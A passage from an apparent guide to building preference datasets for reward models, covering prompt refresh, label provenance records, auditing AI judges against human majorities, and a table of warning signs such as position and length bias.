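The refresh should use prompts from the coming policy run. Wang and colleagues found that prompts unfamiliar to the Nemotron-Cascade reward model often made training unstable or made it collapse. Pairs from those prompts are probably most useful when they are hard for the reward model. For its final training stage, *RightDiff* saved 5,000 pairs that its model had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

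Before paying for the refresh, the team should check that the policy has improved. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people and four AI judges compared a model's answers to 150 prompts from before and after training. The people didn't know which answer was which. A verdict that changed with the order of the answers counted as a tie, and the researchers reported the human and AI majorities separately. With 150 prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the comparison can detect a clear improvement but not a small one.

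### 10. Record where everything came from

Recording starts on the first day. For each label, the team should store:

- the source and licence of the prompt
- the model and settings behind each answer
- the order on the screen
- the annotator's number and the guideline version
- the time taken, the raw label and any reason given
- every filter that later removed or changed the label

A team can separate the effect of answer order from differences in model strength by randomising the order and recording which model wrote each answer. In the HelpSteer2 data, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggested that stronger models might have written more of the second answers, or that annotators favoured whichever answer they read last.

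### When can AI annotators replace people?

Recent work often relies on existing human labels and AI judges. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) took its training comparisons from four public sources, had a large Qwen3.5 model judge each pair again, and discarded pairs where the model contradicted the original label. About 109,000 pairs remained. This method is cheap, but it can discard hard pairs with correct labels. Meta saw a related effect when a strict AI filter removed too many difficult prompts from its fine-tuning data for code and lowered benchmark scores. The team then revised answers to the hardest prompts until the answers passed.

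Sometimes a team doesn't need an annotator. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that assuming a larger model's answer was better than a smaller model's worked about as well for preference tuning as using GPT-4o's labels, except on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. This exception suggests that a judge is more useful for conversational quality than for skills such as mathematics.

Where a judge is necessary, an AI model can replace people on a topic if it agrees with the human majority about as often as another person does and its mistakes don't lean in one direction. The second condition matters because a single model repeats the same mistakes, which would vary across many people. People should still label the evaluation set and any topics where AI judges have known biases (such as flattery) or the team wants expert judgement.

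The five-label evaluation set allows an audit at no extra human cost:

1. Give the AI judge the same guidelines as the annotators. In the Skywork pipeline, Liu and colleagues removed only the instructions about tools the judge lacked, then added up to eight human-verified examples.
2. Use half of the evaluation pairs to improve the judge's prompt and the other half for the audit. Show every pair in both orders.
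3. Compare the judge with the majority of three human labels, then compare a fourth person with the same majority.
4. Repeat the comparison for each important topic. Fifty pairs give a standard error of about six points, so a critical topic may need more.
5. Read the pairs on which all five people disagree with the judge, and look for a common feature such as length or confidence.
6. Run the audit again whenever the judge or the models writing the answers change.

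A team still needs this audit even when its AI judges agree closely with one another. In *TaP* (2025), three computer science doctoral students and several AI models labelled 300 pairs of Chinese answers. Agreement was almost 80% among the students and more than 90% among the models. The models may have agreed more because they were more accurate or because they shared the same mistakes. Two judges that are each wrong on 20% of pairs would agree 68% of the time if their errors were independent, and every time if their errors were identical (computed here). The models agreed with the students about 80% to 90% of the time, which is reassuring for that task, but three computer science students are a narrow sample of users.

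### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and comparisons often pick different winners | Have the same people repeat both formats | If the repeats are stable, choose the criteria that fit the use; if not, rewrite the guidelines |
| The answer in one position wins more often | Swap the order on a sample | Randomise the order for people and use both orders for AI judges |
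| More labels don't improve the reward model | Train on half the data, then on all of it | Change the prompts or pairs before buying more labels |
| Scores rise with length | Measure the link among answers to the same prompt | Limit length differences in pairs, then check for new biases |
| AI judges agree with each other more than with people | Compare them with human majorities, by topic | Return the weak topics to people |
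| Difficult prompts disappear after filtering | Compare the mix of prompts before and after | Relabel doubtful pairs instead of dropping them |
| The policy's answers all get similar scores | Score several of its answers to each prompt | Buy comparisons between those answers |
| Reward rises but people see no improvement | Run a blind comparison with the earlier policy | Stop training earlier and refresh the feedback |
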